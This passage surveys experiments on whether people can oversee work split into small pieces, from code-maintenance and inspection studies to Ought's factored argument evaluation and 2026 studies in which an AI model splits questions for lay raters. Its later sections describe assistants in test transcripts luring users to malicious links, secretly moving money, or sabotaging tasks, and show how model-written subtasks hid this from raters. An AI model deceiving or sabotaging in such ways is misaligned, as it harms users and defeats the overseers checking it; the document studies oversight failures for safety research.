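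Participants first made the same change to an unrelated program for a bank machine, so that the researchers could adjust for individual skill. They then made four changes to the coffee machine, each building on the last. They added a button that returns the customer's coins, added bouillon to the menu, made the machine check that it had the ingredients for the chosen drink, and let customers mix their own drink from the available ingredients. Within each level of experience, the researchers randomly assigned people to a version, which avoided the problem that had spoiled Daly's comparison.

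Only the senior consultants benefited from the delegated version, the design that experts recommend; they needed less time with it. Undergraduates and junior consultants had serious trouble understanding that version and did far better with the centralised one. The gap is clearest in *The Effect of Task Order on the Maintainability of Object-Oriented Software* (Wang and Arisholm, 2007), which reuses the data from the 59 students. After adjustment for skill, 69 per cent of those with the centralised version got the last and hardest change right, against 25 per cent of those with the delegated version. Wang and Arisholm report that intermediate consultants also found the centralised version easier.

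This is almost exactly the comparison needed to test the claim about skill, and the result goes against the claim, because the delegated version widened the gap between juniors and seniors. Arisholm and Sjøberg conclude that if a company lets its senior people design a system, its less skilled people may be unable to maintain it.

The finding about novices is fairly solid. It first appeared in a 1999 experiment with 48 students working with pen and paper, which Wang, Arisholm and Jaccheri summarise in *Educational Approach to an Experiment in a Software Architecture Course*. Wang and Arisholm later gave 66 students at another university the first three changes in reverse order, starting with the hardest. Both groups did badly on the last change, but the group with the centralised version did better, with 18 per cent correct against 8 per cent for the delegated version. On the three earlier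 changes, the difference between the designs was small enough to be chance. The same researcher was involved in all of these experiments, so nobody has checked the result independently, as Daly did with Korson's. The finding about senior consultants has much less support, since it comes from 36 people, 19 of whom worked with the delegated version.

The size of the program matters more. It was only 400 lines long, so a novice with the centralised version could read the one big class in an afternoon and see nearly everything. That wouldn't work with a program a thousand times longer. Both versions were also modular to some degree, so the experiment compares a coarse division with a fine one and provides little evidence about having no division at all. All the participants were new to the program, and Wang and Arisholm don't expect their results to hold for people who already know the system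 well, which would include an overseer who has watched the same system for months.

### Why novices got lost, and what helped them

Arisholm thinks novices understand a program by tracing it in their heads, step by step, in the order the computer would run it. Suppose a customer orders a coffee. In the centralised version, the novice can follow the code that finds the price, checks the payment and selects the dispensers without leaving FrontPanel. In the delegated version, FrontPanel calls Product, which calls Recipe, which calls the dispensers to release the ingredients in sequence. Each class is simple, but the novice has to remember their place every time they jump to another.

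Wang and Arisholm connect this to the delocalised plan, an older idea from Elliot Soloway and colleagues. A delocalised plan is a set of steps that serve one purpose but lie in different parts of a program. Wang and Arisholm suggest that experienced programmers cope because they have seen similar arrangements before. A senior consultant who sees a class called Recipe can guess what it does and where it fits without tracing the code. This explanation is plausible, but it is an interpretation, because the researchers mainly measured time and correctness.

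If it is right, a picture of how the classes work together should help. Arisholm and three other researchers tested this with 98 students in Norway and Canada, who all worked with the delegated version. Some received full documentation in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for diagrams of a program's classes and the messages that pass between them. According to Arisholm, extensive diagrams make the delegated version easier, especially for novices. The abstract of *The impact of UML documentation on software maintenance* (2006) limits the effect to complex tasks and to people who are "past a certain learning curve". So the diagrams reduced one demand on skill but added a smaller one, because people had to learn to use them. They also had to update the diagrams as they changed the program.

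Working with a partner also helped juniors with the delegated version. *Evaluating Pair Programming with Respect to System Complexity and Programmer Expertise* (Arisholm, Gallis and colleagues, 2007) compared 98 pairs of consultants with 99 consultants who had worked alone a few years earlier. Over both versions together, pairs were not significantly faster or more often correct, and they used 84 per cent more working time to get a correct solution. On the delegated version, however, pairs produced 48 per cent more correct solutions than individuals. Most of that gain came from juniors. In Arisholm's slides, pairs of juniors were correct about two and a half times as often as single juniors on the delegated version, while pairs of seniors were correct no more often than single seniors.

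A second person of the same modest skill therefore made up for some of what the juniors lacked. This is more encouraging than the calculation for three checkers who vote separately, in which people with the same blind spots add little. The partners in each pair talked to each other and could both look at the whole program, so one could keep track of the overall path while the other read a class. An overseer who may look at only one module can't keep track of the overall path, no matter how many colleagues are looking at the other modules.

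### Success without understanding

The results of Tempero and colleagues at first seem to contradict the coffee-machine experiments. They gave 40 advanced computing students 30 minutes to change the order in which a program lists its results. Nine of the 20 students with the more modular design succeeded, compared with three of the 20 with the less modular one. By the test they used, a gap that large would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time if modularity made no difference. An exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives about 8 per cent.

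The results disagree mostly because the tasks differed. Tempero and colleagues picked two designs, both written by earlier students, according to how well each isolated the code for ordering the list. In the more modular design, the ordering rule was a single line near the top of a file. In the other, it was ten lines in the middle of a 65-line method (a named piece of code inside a class). Modularity helped there because the change fitted inside one module. Letting customers mix their own coffee involves the menu, the recipe and the dispensers, so dividing the code finely got in the way. Tempero and colleagues say they judged modularity only with respect to the change they had in mind, because a design can be very modular for one task and hardly modular for another.

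They also asked each student four questions about which classes and methods displayed and ordered the results. Students with the more modular design got 2.4 right on average and those with the less modular design got 3.0, a difference that could also be due to chance. In the less modular group, eleven students answered everything correctly, but only three of them made the change successfully. In the more modular group, all seven students who answered everything correctly made the change. Two others in that group succeeded without answering everything correctly, and one of them had got no questions right.

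Some of this may come from the questions, because a design with fewer classes offers fewer wrong answers to choose from. Still, the student with no correct answers resembles Daly's fast finishers, since both completed a task in a program they could not explain. Modular design makes this possible, which is useful for a programmer in a hurry. For an overseer it also has a drawback, because someone who has found the right line has no particular reason to look at anything else.

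Expert programmers also leave code unread. Koenemann and Robertson (1991), in *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension*, watched experts modify a complex program and found that they tried to understand only the parts they considered relevant to the task. Whether this is safe depends on how well they judge relevance. Wang and Arisholm describe an older study by Littman and colleagues, in which some programmers read the whole program systematically and others read only the code related to their task. The selective readers learned how the program was laid out but not how its components interact when it runs, and they made more errors as a result.

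### Finding defects that are spread over several modules

All of these experiments measured how well people understand or change a program. Testing whether people notice existing errors requires giving them a program with known defects and counting how many they report. Dunsmore, Roper and Wood did this with programs made of classes in *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation* (2000), and followed it with two more experiments. (A different Dunsmore worked on the 1981 quiz.) Their participants were third-year computing students with at least two years of programming experience, who looked for defects by reading Java code.

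In the first experiment, 47 students looked for 20 defects in whatever way they liked. Every student found the two easiest defects, and nobody found the two hardest. When the researchers looked for what the hard defects had in common, they found that many were delocalised, meaning that the information someone needs to recognise the defect lies in several parts of the software. Averaging the published discovery rates gives 51 per cent for the nine delocalised defects and 76 per cent for the eleven local ones. The pattern has exceptions, since one of the two easiest defects was delocalised and one local defect was found by only a third of the students.

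A short method called isRegistered shows why such code is hard to check. It takes an e-mail address, goes through a list of users, and should report whether any of them has that address. Its central line takes a user from the list with elementAt, gets that user's address with getEmail, and compares it with the given address using equals. isRegistered doesn't define any of these three methods, so a careful inspector has to look up what each one does, even though the names make it look obvious.

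The comparison is the part most likely to mislead a reader. If `getEmail` returns ordinary text, `equals` compares the characters. If it returns another kind of object whose class doesn't define its own comparison, Java uses a default that only checks whether the two are the same object in memory. The method would then fail to recognise registered users, even though its code looked the same. Someone who reads only `isRegistered` can't tell which comparison Java will use.

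The method as printed also contains an error that an inspector can see without reading the rest of the program. It initially sets a variable called `found` to false, then sets it to false again, instead of true, when it reaches a matching address. It therefore reports every user as unregistered.

Dunsmore and colleagues argue that small methods, inheritance between classes, and shared libraries make delocalisation worse in object-oriented programs by spreading related information across the code. These features also make each piece short and give it one clear job. If they are right, making individual modules easier to read can make some defects harder to find. But their experiments don't prove this, because they never compared the same defects in a more modular and a less modular program.

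The second experiment, with 64 students, tested whether a better way of reading would help. Half of the seeded defects were delocalised. Some inspectors read as they pleased, while others followed a systematic procedure. Those following the procedure began with the classes that depended least on the rest, looked up every reference to other code, and wrote a brief summary of what each method does, in effect writing the specifications that the program lacked. When a later class used one of those methods, they could consult the summary instead of rereading the code.

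The systematic readers found slightly more defects on average, but the difference was not significant. Delocalised defects were again harder to find. As a group, the systematic readers found every defect, while those who read freely missed some. A team that pooled its findings might therefore gain more from systematic reading than the averages suggest.

In the third experiment, the researchers divided 69 students equally between systematic reading and two new techniques. One was a checklist of questions, such as whether every variable starts with a meaningful value and whether a class replaces the inherited methods that need to behave differently. Checklist users also started with the classes that depended least on others. The other was to follow a use case, a task that a user wants to complete, through the program. An inspector might imagine a customer cancelling a seat on a flight that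 leaves today, predict what each method should do, and compare that with the code. Eight of the 14 defects were delocalised.

| Technique | Defects found, out of 14 | False alarms per inspector | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 7.3 | 3.4 | 72 |
| Systematic reading | 6.2 | 3.2 | 77 |
| Use cases | 5.7 | 2.9 | 82 |

The checklist performed best and took the least time, although the differences in detection were only weakly significant and the differences in false alarms were not significant. Delocalised defects were no longer concentrated among the hardest to find, which suggests that the techniques helped with them. Systematic reading seemed particularly effective for these defects, since it had the most that were found by more than 60 per cent of inspectors.

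The researchers wrote the checklist from what they had learned in the first two experiments, so it probably steered inspectors towards the kinds of mistakes the researchers had already seen and seeded. A good checklist should reflect past errors, but its success depends on new errors resembling old ones and, as with a good specification, on someone with experience having written it.

Even with the checklist, the average inspector found only 52 per cent of the defects, and with every technique about a third of the reports were false alarms. These students had around 90 minutes and couldn't run the code, so professionals with testing tools would surely do better. The experiments can't show how much better, or whether the gap between students and professionals would be larger for delocalised defects than for local ones, though the coffee-machine results suggest it would be.

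All three techniques did poorly on defects of omission, where something that should have been in the code was missing. One of the 14 defects escaped all 69 inspectors.

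## People who judge one piece without seeing the rest

The students who inspected Java code could open any file. In a stricter test of modular oversight, each judge sees only one piece and can't make up for a bad division by reading the others. Ought ran a test like this with human judges and described it in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020).

### Film reviews, one step at a time

An expert on Ought's staff read a film review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90 per cent confident that the claim was true or that it was false. Either way, the expert then argued for the claim in a small tree, with a few subclaims supporting the main claim and short quotations from the review supporting each subclaim. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations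 meant to undermine the steps in the argument.

The judges did not see the review. Some saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely that subclaim was to be true. At least four people judged each step. Ought combined their answers into one number per step, and if any step's number was too low, the main claim counted as false.

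Ought analysed 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false, and collected 2,722 judgements. Of these, 826 were about the claim without evidence (depth 0), 344 were about the claim with quotations directly beneath it (depth 1), and 1,552 were about the steps of the full trees (depth 2), with about four steps per tree. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted, and accuracy is the share of all claims it classified correctly.

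| Depth | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | False claims flagged | True claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 26 of 26 | 23 of 25 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 24 of 26 | 16 of 25 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 24 of 25 | 14 of 24 |

(The counts for the first two rows add up to 51 claims, because Ought had built 51 trees and seems to have left two of them in.)

At depth 2, the detection rate was 96 per cent, but the false-alarm rate was 58 per cent. Rejecting every claim unread would have given an accuracy of 51 per cent. The judges at depth 0 were in roughly the position of someone who had not read the claims. Their median answer was 50 per cent for true and false claims alike, and when they had to choose, they got 20 of 51 right.

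These are also the most favourable numbers available, because Ought chose how to combine the judgements after seeing the data. It did this separately for each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80 per cent. The rule chosen for depth 2 takes the first percentile of the judgements on each step, which in practice is the most doubtful judgement, and rejects the claim if that number is 23 per cent or lower. An average tree received about 32 judgements, and a single very doubtful one was enough to reject the claim.

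Other rules give different results. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent, precision drops to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.59. The method then flags about two-thirds of the false claims and half of the true ones, which is not much better than chance. Keeping the 25th percentile but lowering the threshold to 25 per cent would flag nine false claims and only one true one. An overseer could trust those flags, but would miss 16 of the 25 false claims. Ought had set a threshold in advance, based on earlier work, but the experiment had changed too much for it to be useful. A real overseer wouldn't have the right answers to tune the rule with.

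The rule matters so much because the judges disagreed widely about the same steps. They also tended to believe what they read, and the average judgement was above 50 per cent for most steps, even when the expert had written the claim to be false. Some true claims convinced nearly everyone, but no false claim struck nearly everyone as false.

### How false claims got through

To study the mistakes, Ought used the 25th percentile and the 50 per cent threshold, which let nine false claims through. One was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The expert supported it with two quotations from a review, "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". Someone who sees only these lines will probably picture teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. This is clear from other parts of the review, where the reviewer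 mentions, for instance, that one of them is a college graduate.

The second expert knew this but could only answer with quotations, and had about 200 characters for them. Sometimes 300 would have been enough. In other cases the context that countered the quotation was spread over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters. Ought describes the claim as more than 60 per cent likely given the quotation alone, but less than 10 per cent likely given the whole review. The problem resembles a delocalised defect in a program, because the judge could not have discovered that the quotations were misleading by reading them more carefully.

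Another false claim was that the reviewer of a film banned in China was glad that the film's political statement had nevertheless spread around the world. In fact, the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. According to the subclaims, the reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history and its criticism of Chinese Communism, describes its politically charged reception, and is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban. Together these seem to support the claim, but none of them states that the reviewer was glad about the spread of the political statement.

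In the Chinese film example, the judges had everything they needed to see the gap but missed it. They overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims that got through. The student code inspectors were also weak at finding defects of omission. So isolation explains the error about the activists, but the error about the film is closer to a lack of skill or attention, and showing the judges a smaller piece did not prevent it.

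The rules of the experiment made this worse. The second expert could respond only with quotations from a film review, so they might have seen the gap in the reasoning but had no way to point it out. That is an easier problem than an obfuscated argument, in which the critic can't find the flaw at all. Ought proposed letting critics write their own claims, which seems an obvious improvement, but it had not tried this when it published.

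The method also rejected 12 true claims under the same rule. The experts' mistakes, such as writing an ambiguous claim or choosing weak evidence, contributed to eight of these. In six cases the evidence was indirect. One review described a woman who deals with a racist at work, a truck belching smoke in front of her, and a stranger who gives away the plot of the novel she is reading. The paragraph as a whole makes the film sound good, but hardly any single sentence does, so it is hard to convey that impression in a short quotation.

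Unlike most of the programming experiments, this one tested whether people catch errors. It provides much less evidence about skill, because it didn't compare skilled judges with unskilled ones. It also had no comparison group that read the whole review, although a review takes only a few minutes to read, so it can't show whether splitting helped or hindered the judges. The experts knew the purpose of the experiment and chose claims that suited small trees. Ought couldn't show that depth 2 was better than depth 1, so the subclaims may have added nothing to the quotations.

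Evans (2020) announced the results on a forum in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. A reader, Wei Dai, later commented there that the results did not seem very conclusive, and could not find any newer experiments from Ought.

### Paid workers who check each other

Online labour markets give some idea of how well people do small tasks when many of them work on one job. Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) built Soylent, a word processor that sends a writer's text to paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Their rule of thumb, based on dozens of earlier experiments, was that about 30 per cent of what workers produce on open-ended tasks is poor. Some workers do as little as possible, while others do too much, such as one who was asked to reword a phrase and supplied ten adjectives in a row.

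Find-fix-verify splits editing into three jobs for different people. Several workers first mark passages that need attention, and the program keeps a passage if at least 20 per cent of them agree on it. Three to five workers then rewrite each passage, and three to five new workers vote on the rewrites. Workers could see the whole paragraph around a passage, so they were less isolated than Ought's judges.

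In the proofreading test, Bernstein and colleagues labelled 49 errors in five short texts. The workers caught 33 of them, or 67 per cent, and Microsoft Word's checker caught 15. Together they caught 82 per cent, because they tended to find different errors. An overseer can gain a lot from a second checker that misses different errors, which is consistent with the calculation about shared blind spots.

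The shortening test gives separate figures for the voters. Of 126 suggested rewrites, 37 were ungrammatical. The voters removed 19 of these (51 per cent), but also 15 of the 89 grammatical ones (17 per cent). Voting therefore reduced the share of ungrammatical rewrites from 29 to 20 per cent, a modest gain for an extra round of paid work on a question as simple as whether a sentence is grammatical. The instructions were partly at fault, because they told every voter to pick at least one rewrite with language problems and at least one that changed the meaning, even if they saw nothing wrong.

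Voters did better when they only had to choose the best option. In the proofreading test, 28 of the 62 suggested corrections were ungrammatical, but the system still fixed 29 of the 33 errors that workers had caught. If two of four suggestions are good, a voter can recognise one of them and ignore the rest. An overseer who must decide whether a single answer is acceptable doesn't have that advantage.

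Bernstein and colleagues also ran into an interface error. A technical sentence described two parts of a key, giving each a description followed by its name in brackets. One worker shortened the sentence by cutting the name of one part, while another, working on a different passage, cut the description of the other. Either cut alone was fine, but together they left a sentence whose halves did not match. In another text, the author had written "GUI" (graphical user interface) instead of "GUIs", and the workers missed the mistake because they didn't know what a GUI was.

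In *Break It Down* (2015), Cheng, Teevan and colleagues compared doing tasks whole with doing them in pieces. Each of their 110 workers added up a receipt, sorted seven lines of numbers, or transcribed half a minute of speech, and did the task both ways. In the whole version of the receipt task, for example, workers saw all ten prices and entered the sum, while in the split version they saw one price at a time and added it to a running total.

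Workers made fewer mistakes in all three tasks when the work was split into pieces. In the researchers' statistical model, the chance that a worker who wasn't interrupted would get a receipt wrong fell from about 10 per cent to 5 per cent. The split versions took longer overall, though transcription hardly slowed down, probably because people were already pausing the recording to work in pieces. On average, 77 per cent of workers found the pieces easier. Cheng and colleagues suggest that splitting a task makes people write down steps they would otherwise hold in their heads.

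This is good evidence that splitting work into small pieces can improve its quality. But it measures people's own mistakes, not whether they notice other people's. The same person also did all the pieces, so nobody had to understand someone else's part of the job. And a running total is a nearly ideal interface, because it contains everything the next step needs.

### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, although it could process only about 1,500 words at a time. A program split each book into chunks. The model summarised each chunk, then repeatedly summarised groups of summaries until only one was left. The program also gave the model summaries of earlier parts for context.

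People supplied the training signal by writing example summaries and choosing the better of two summaries. They judged each summary only against the text the model was given directly, so a person judging a summary of ten chapter summaries didn't have to read the book. The researchers estimated that having people read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

For the final test, Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 recent books and rate summaries of it from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries got a 6, a score some human summaries also got, but on average the model's summaries were clearly worse than people's. Its whole-book summaries also scored lower than its work on any individual subtask. Wu and colleagues were not surprised, because mistakes at every level end up in the final summary.

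For example, in a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance, but the model reported that he had proposed marriage. If the next level of summary repeats this error, a judge who compares it only with the summaries it came from will find that it matches and rate it highly. Later checks will miss the error too, because they test only whether each summary matches the ones it was made from.

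Some faults also don't appear in any single summary. The best summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* from a more simply trained version of the model spends two sentences on a woman named Laura who has breast cancer, and none on Obama's election as president. Both sentences about Laura could be true to the book. Wu and colleagues also worry about the opposite case, in which small signs of love or resentment run through a whole novel but each is too minor to include in a chapter summary, so the theme is missing from the chapter summaries.

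The raters in the experiment scored the quality of the output. Nobody planted mistakes or counted how many the judges of single pieces noticed, so the experiment didn't test whether they catch errors. It does show that good marks for the parts can overstate the quality of the whole. The tree of summaries has one advantage for an overseer, because someone who already doubts the marriage proposal can trace it down through the levels to the original passage.

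### Programming in ten-minute turns

In most of these experiments, the people doing the small tasks had no say in how the work was divided. In late 2018, Ought had run a relay in which the players had to work out for themselves how to divide a mathematical puzzle. Each programmer worked on it for ten minutes, then left their notes and code to someone who had never seen it.

The puzzles came from the website Project Euler, and a player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each. The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 puzzles and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, which might have been enough for one person to solve many of them. But the time was spread unevenly, and 15 of the puzzles had chains of five people or fewer. The organisers made no proper comparison with people working alone, and concluded only that the relay is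 probably less efficient when the players are inexperienced.

Some players spent their whole turn reading what others had left. One recalled ten-page documents that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had set a task that needed no knowledge of the puzzle, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Such a task is a module with a specification, which the next person can finish in ten minutes.

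The relay mainly tested whether a chain of people could produce an answer, but its longest chain is also evidence about finding errors. That chain had 41 players and failed at least partly because one line of code treated the first digit of a number incorrectly. Every player who came after the mistake could read all the code, but the line was still there when the last player finished. To recognise the error, a player had to understand both the puzzle and the program, and ten minutes was too short for that.

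### Who does the splitting?

Critics of factored cognition often object that splitting a problem well is the part that takes skill. If so, giving the pieces to less skilled people helps little, because someone with the full skill must first choose the pieces. These critics point to ordinary workplaces, where a product designer who can program often does better than a designer and a programmer who have to explain everything to each other.

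The experiments fit this objection fairly well. Ought's staff built the trees of claims, and the researchers designed the small tasks for online workers. Wu and colleagues used a fixed rule for cutting up books, which was possible because a book is already a sequence of pages. Only the relay players had to find the divisions themselves, and they did worst, but the comparison isn't fair because their puzzles were also much harder than judging a sentence or adding up prices.

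Ought conceded part of the point in its 2018 talk on factored cognition. One example was people deciding whether two sentences contradict each other in a language that none of them knows. In principle they could break the sentences into phrases and work out step by step how the meanings combine, but finding the right way to break them up is much harder than answering the original question is for someone who speaks the language. Ought also mentioned problems from the middle of a mathematics textbook. Someone who joins for only fifteen minutes lacks the concepts that readers build up through the earlier exercises and need to make the next one manageable.

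Ought's answer was that people can also delegate the work of dividing the problem. The person at the top first asks what approach would work, then asks others to carry it out. This may help, but people usually discover a good way to divide a problem by working on it for a while and making mistakes. Someone who sees only the question "how should we approach this?" lacks that experience and would need much of it passed on to them.

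Defenders of factored cognition reply that the experiments were far too small to settle the matter. The trees had at most two levels below the main claim, while the theory describes enormous ones. The participants also had little training and no time to develop shared habits. Some supporters had expected the relay to fail because ten minutes is barely enough to explain a hard problem to another person. They would have been more hopeful about half an hour. Copies of one AI model could also have an advantage over people, since researchers would only have to work out once how the copies should cooperate, while every new group of people has to learn it again.

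These replies are reasonable, and 49 film reviews can't show that large trees don't work. But a larger tree isn't automatically better. Under the best rule in Ought's experiment, 10 of 24 true claims survived about four steps each, which implies a survival rate of roughly 81 per cent per step if the steps fail independently. At that rate, fewer than 2 per cent of true claims would survive twenty steps. Larger trees would therefore need steps that are much easier to judge, or a more forgiving rule than rejecting a claim for one bad step. The results from receipts and transcription give some hope that smaller steps are easier, but the only direct test of adding a level, the comparison between depth 1 and depth 2, found no clear benefit.

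The objection is also weaker for oversight than for problem-solving, because the system that did the work can break it into steps for a lay overseer. The overseer still has to judge whether the steps together support the conclusion. People got this judgement wrong about the Chinese film, even with only four subclaims to consider.

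## Human raters given subtasks by an AI

In most of those experiments, people decided in advance how to divide the work, but in two experiments from 2026, an AI model divided it. The model split each question into subtasks, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to lay raters. Unlike Ought's judges, who saw only a single step, these raters could read the whole question alongside its subtasks.

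### Splitting the questions a model finds hardest

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions from nine existing tests of expert knowledge, fact-finding, reasoning, reading long texts and detecting deception, and put them to 420 online workers and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. Most of the questions were easier for the model. On the 952 questions used in the main comparison, the model was right 69 per cent of the time, and the workers' majority answer was right 50 per cent of the time.

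The researchers tried subtasks only on the 191 questions where the model was least confident, with 59 new raters. The procedure had three steps.

1. GPT-5-mini splits the question into subtasks, about nine on average. It answers each one and states its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. The rater must answer every subtask on which the model's confidence is below 0.8, and may change the other answers.
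3. GPT-5-mini combines all the answers into a final one.

Xu and colleagues used 69 of the 191 questions for tuning and reported results on the other 122. The table shows these results as question counts, calculated from their percentages. Its last column also includes questions from the tuning set and from pilot rounds.

| Kind of question | Questions | Right: people unaided | Right: with subtasks | Right: model alone | Subtasks sent to people |
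|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact search | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 | 49% |
| Long reading | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0.5% |
| Very hard expert questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 33% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 21% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 23% |
| Deception (three sets) | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 | 5% |
| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 | 20% |

Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on fact search, 25 on long reading and 18 on the expert questions, but these gains amount to only two, four and two more correct answers. Over all 122 questions, people given subtasks did worse than unaided people, and the model alone did best.

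Fact search is the most convincing success. These questions chain several lookups, such as finding a politician who joined a BBC council in the same year as two other events. Each lookup makes sense on its own, the model often identified the ones it was unsure of, and raters could search the web. The two expert questions answered correctly were similar. One was about a particular note in a Scarlatti sonata, which a layperson can look up once told what to look for.

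The gain on long reading is almost no evidence about human raters, because the model sent them only one subtask in 200. Xu and colleagues suggest that splitting the question helped focus attention on the relevant passages. A simpler explanation is that the model was answering by itself, since the result equals the model's own score.

The graduate-level science questions required several kinds of expert knowledge at once, such as interpreting a spectrum while working out a molecule's symmetry. On some of them, the model answered every subtask with at least 90 per cent confidence, sent nothing to the rater and still reached a wrong conclusion. The drop from six to one may be exaggerated. The correct answer was always listed first, and people picked the first option 38 per cent of the time on these questions, compared with 21 per cent on other multiple-choice questions, which probably raised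 the unaided raters' scores.

Splitting a question can also produce a subtask that depends on judgement as much as the original question does. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant one experiment is to whether an AI system is scheming. Experts may disagree about that, and a wrong answer could invalidate any larger argument that relies on the experiment. It is not known how common such subtasks are in AI safety research.

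### Ten questions about gardening

For the three deception sets, raters read transcripts in which an AI assistant may be acting against its user, and judged whether its behaviour was suspicious. In one set, a tutor may be trying to get the user to click a suspicious link or reveal an e-mail address. In another, an agent may be sabotaging something while doing an office task. In the third, assistants may be defending false answers to factual questions.

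With subtasks, all 17 answers were wrong. The paper's introduction reports this as a gain of zero points, but its detailed results show that accuracy fell to zero on all three sets, from 57, 17 and 100 per cent.

Xu and colleagues read the model's subtasks and found that they covered the subject of each conversation but not whether the assistant was deceiving anyone. In one transcript, a tutor chatted about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The model wrote ten subtasks on topics such as removing weeds, choosing ground cover and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The model wrote 14 subtasks on topics like spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered them all confidently and sent none to the rater.

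A rater could have checked all ten gardening answers and found them correct without learning anything about the link. The film reviews also had a problem with missing evidence, but this case is more extreme because the question itself was missing. Roughly a third of the transcripts in these sets were harmless, so even a system that always answered "not suspicious" would normally have got some right. A score of zero may mean that some of the final answers didn't address the question.

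The rule for sending subtasks to people also failed on these sets. It relies on the model being less confident when it is wrong, but on whole deception questions the model's confidence was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The rule therefore made poor use of the workers, who were about as good unaided as the model at spotting the devious tutors (83 per cent against 82) and made different mistakes. They noticed social manipulation, such as an assistant coaxing out someone's e-mail address, while the model detected suspicious links. Xu and colleagues propose telling the model to write subtasks about the assistant's conduct, or showing raters the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted.

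### More right answers, fewer corrections

Some of the same researchers then tried a version of the first remedy in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash state the overall aim of each task and explain how each subtask relates to it. Gemini answered each subtask several times, and the researchers used the share of matching answers as its confidence. When confidence was high, raters were shown Gemini's answer and could edit it; otherwise they answered the subtask themselves. Gemini then either split the unresolved parts further or drafted a final answer for the rater to review.

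This experiment was much larger, with 3,957 safety-related questions from eight datasets, 416 raters and 35,613 judgements. Three people answered each question unaided, three with subtasks, and three with a list of up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Each group's most common answer counted as its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 3,163 questions the researchers had not used for fitting.

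| Task | Questions | Raters unaided | Raters with subtasks | Gemini alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural knowledge | 1,227 | 71 | 73 | 67 |
| Should a household robot carry out this plan? | 511 | 85 | 84 | 84 |
| Which reply did the user prefer? | 412 | 46 | 45 | 49 |
| Is the assistant's last message deceptive? | 371 | 47 | 48 | 43 |
| Fact search | 240 | 80 | 77 | 89 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 238 | 40 | 48 | 47 |
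| Is the agent sabotaging its task? | 106 | 61 | 72 | 72 |
| Bias and fairness | 58 | 38 | 72 | 72 |

The collapse on deception did not recur. Raters with subtasks did better than unaided raters on the sabotage transcripts, which come from one of the sets Xu and colleagues used. However, the two largest gains in the table brought raters to exactly Gemini's own score, as would happen if they mostly accepted its answers.

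Over all 3,957 questions, the raters' accuracy rose from 62.5 per cent unaided to 64.5 per cent with subtasks. On the questions that Gemini got wrong when it answered alone, their accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. Overall accuracy still rose because Gemini answered about 63.4 per cent of the questions correctly, and on those the raters' accuracy rose by 11.5 points.

| | Correct where Gemini is right (634) | Correct where Gemini is wrong (366) | Correct in total |
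|---|---|---|---|
| Raters unaided | 493 (78%) | 132 (36%) | 625 |
| Raters with subtasks | 565 (89%) | 80 (22%) | 645 |
| Change | +72 | −52 | +20 |

If the raters' only job is to answer questions, subtasks help slightly. An overseer's job is to catch the model's errors, and for that the middle column matters most. Unaided raters would have corrected 132 of Gemini's 366 errors, and raters with subtasks only 80. They would also have replaced fewer of its correct answers with wrong ones, 69 where unaided raters replaced 141. In other words, subtasks roughly halved the false alarms and cut the corrections by about 40 per cent. (The detection rate may be a little higher than the correction rate, since a rater can disagree with a wrong answer and still give another wrong one.)

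To estimate how much of this could be copying, suppose the groups had copied Gemini on a random 40 per cent of questions and answered the rest as they did unaided. Their accuracy where Gemini was wrong would have fallen to 21.7 per cent, almost exactly the observed figure, and their overall accuracy would have been 62.9 per cent. Their actual overall accuracy was 64.5 per cent, so the subtasks seem to have added only about 1.6 percentage points beyond what copying would produce.

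The same trade-off appears in the robot plans, where it matters for safety. Unaided raters rejected 89.7 per cent of the detailed unsafe plans, and raters with subtasks rejected 84.9 per cent. The share of unsafe plans that raters missed therefore rose by almost half, from 10.3 to 15.1 per cent. Raters with subtasks were more accurate on safe plans, so the overall score for this task hardly changed.

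### Answers already filled in

Shi and colleagues meant to give people the uncertain parts of each task. But on the cultural questions, their largest dataset, Gemini had filled in 96 per cent of the subtasks before the rater saw them and had left none blank in 86.5 per cent of sessions, so the raters mostly reviewed Gemini's answers.

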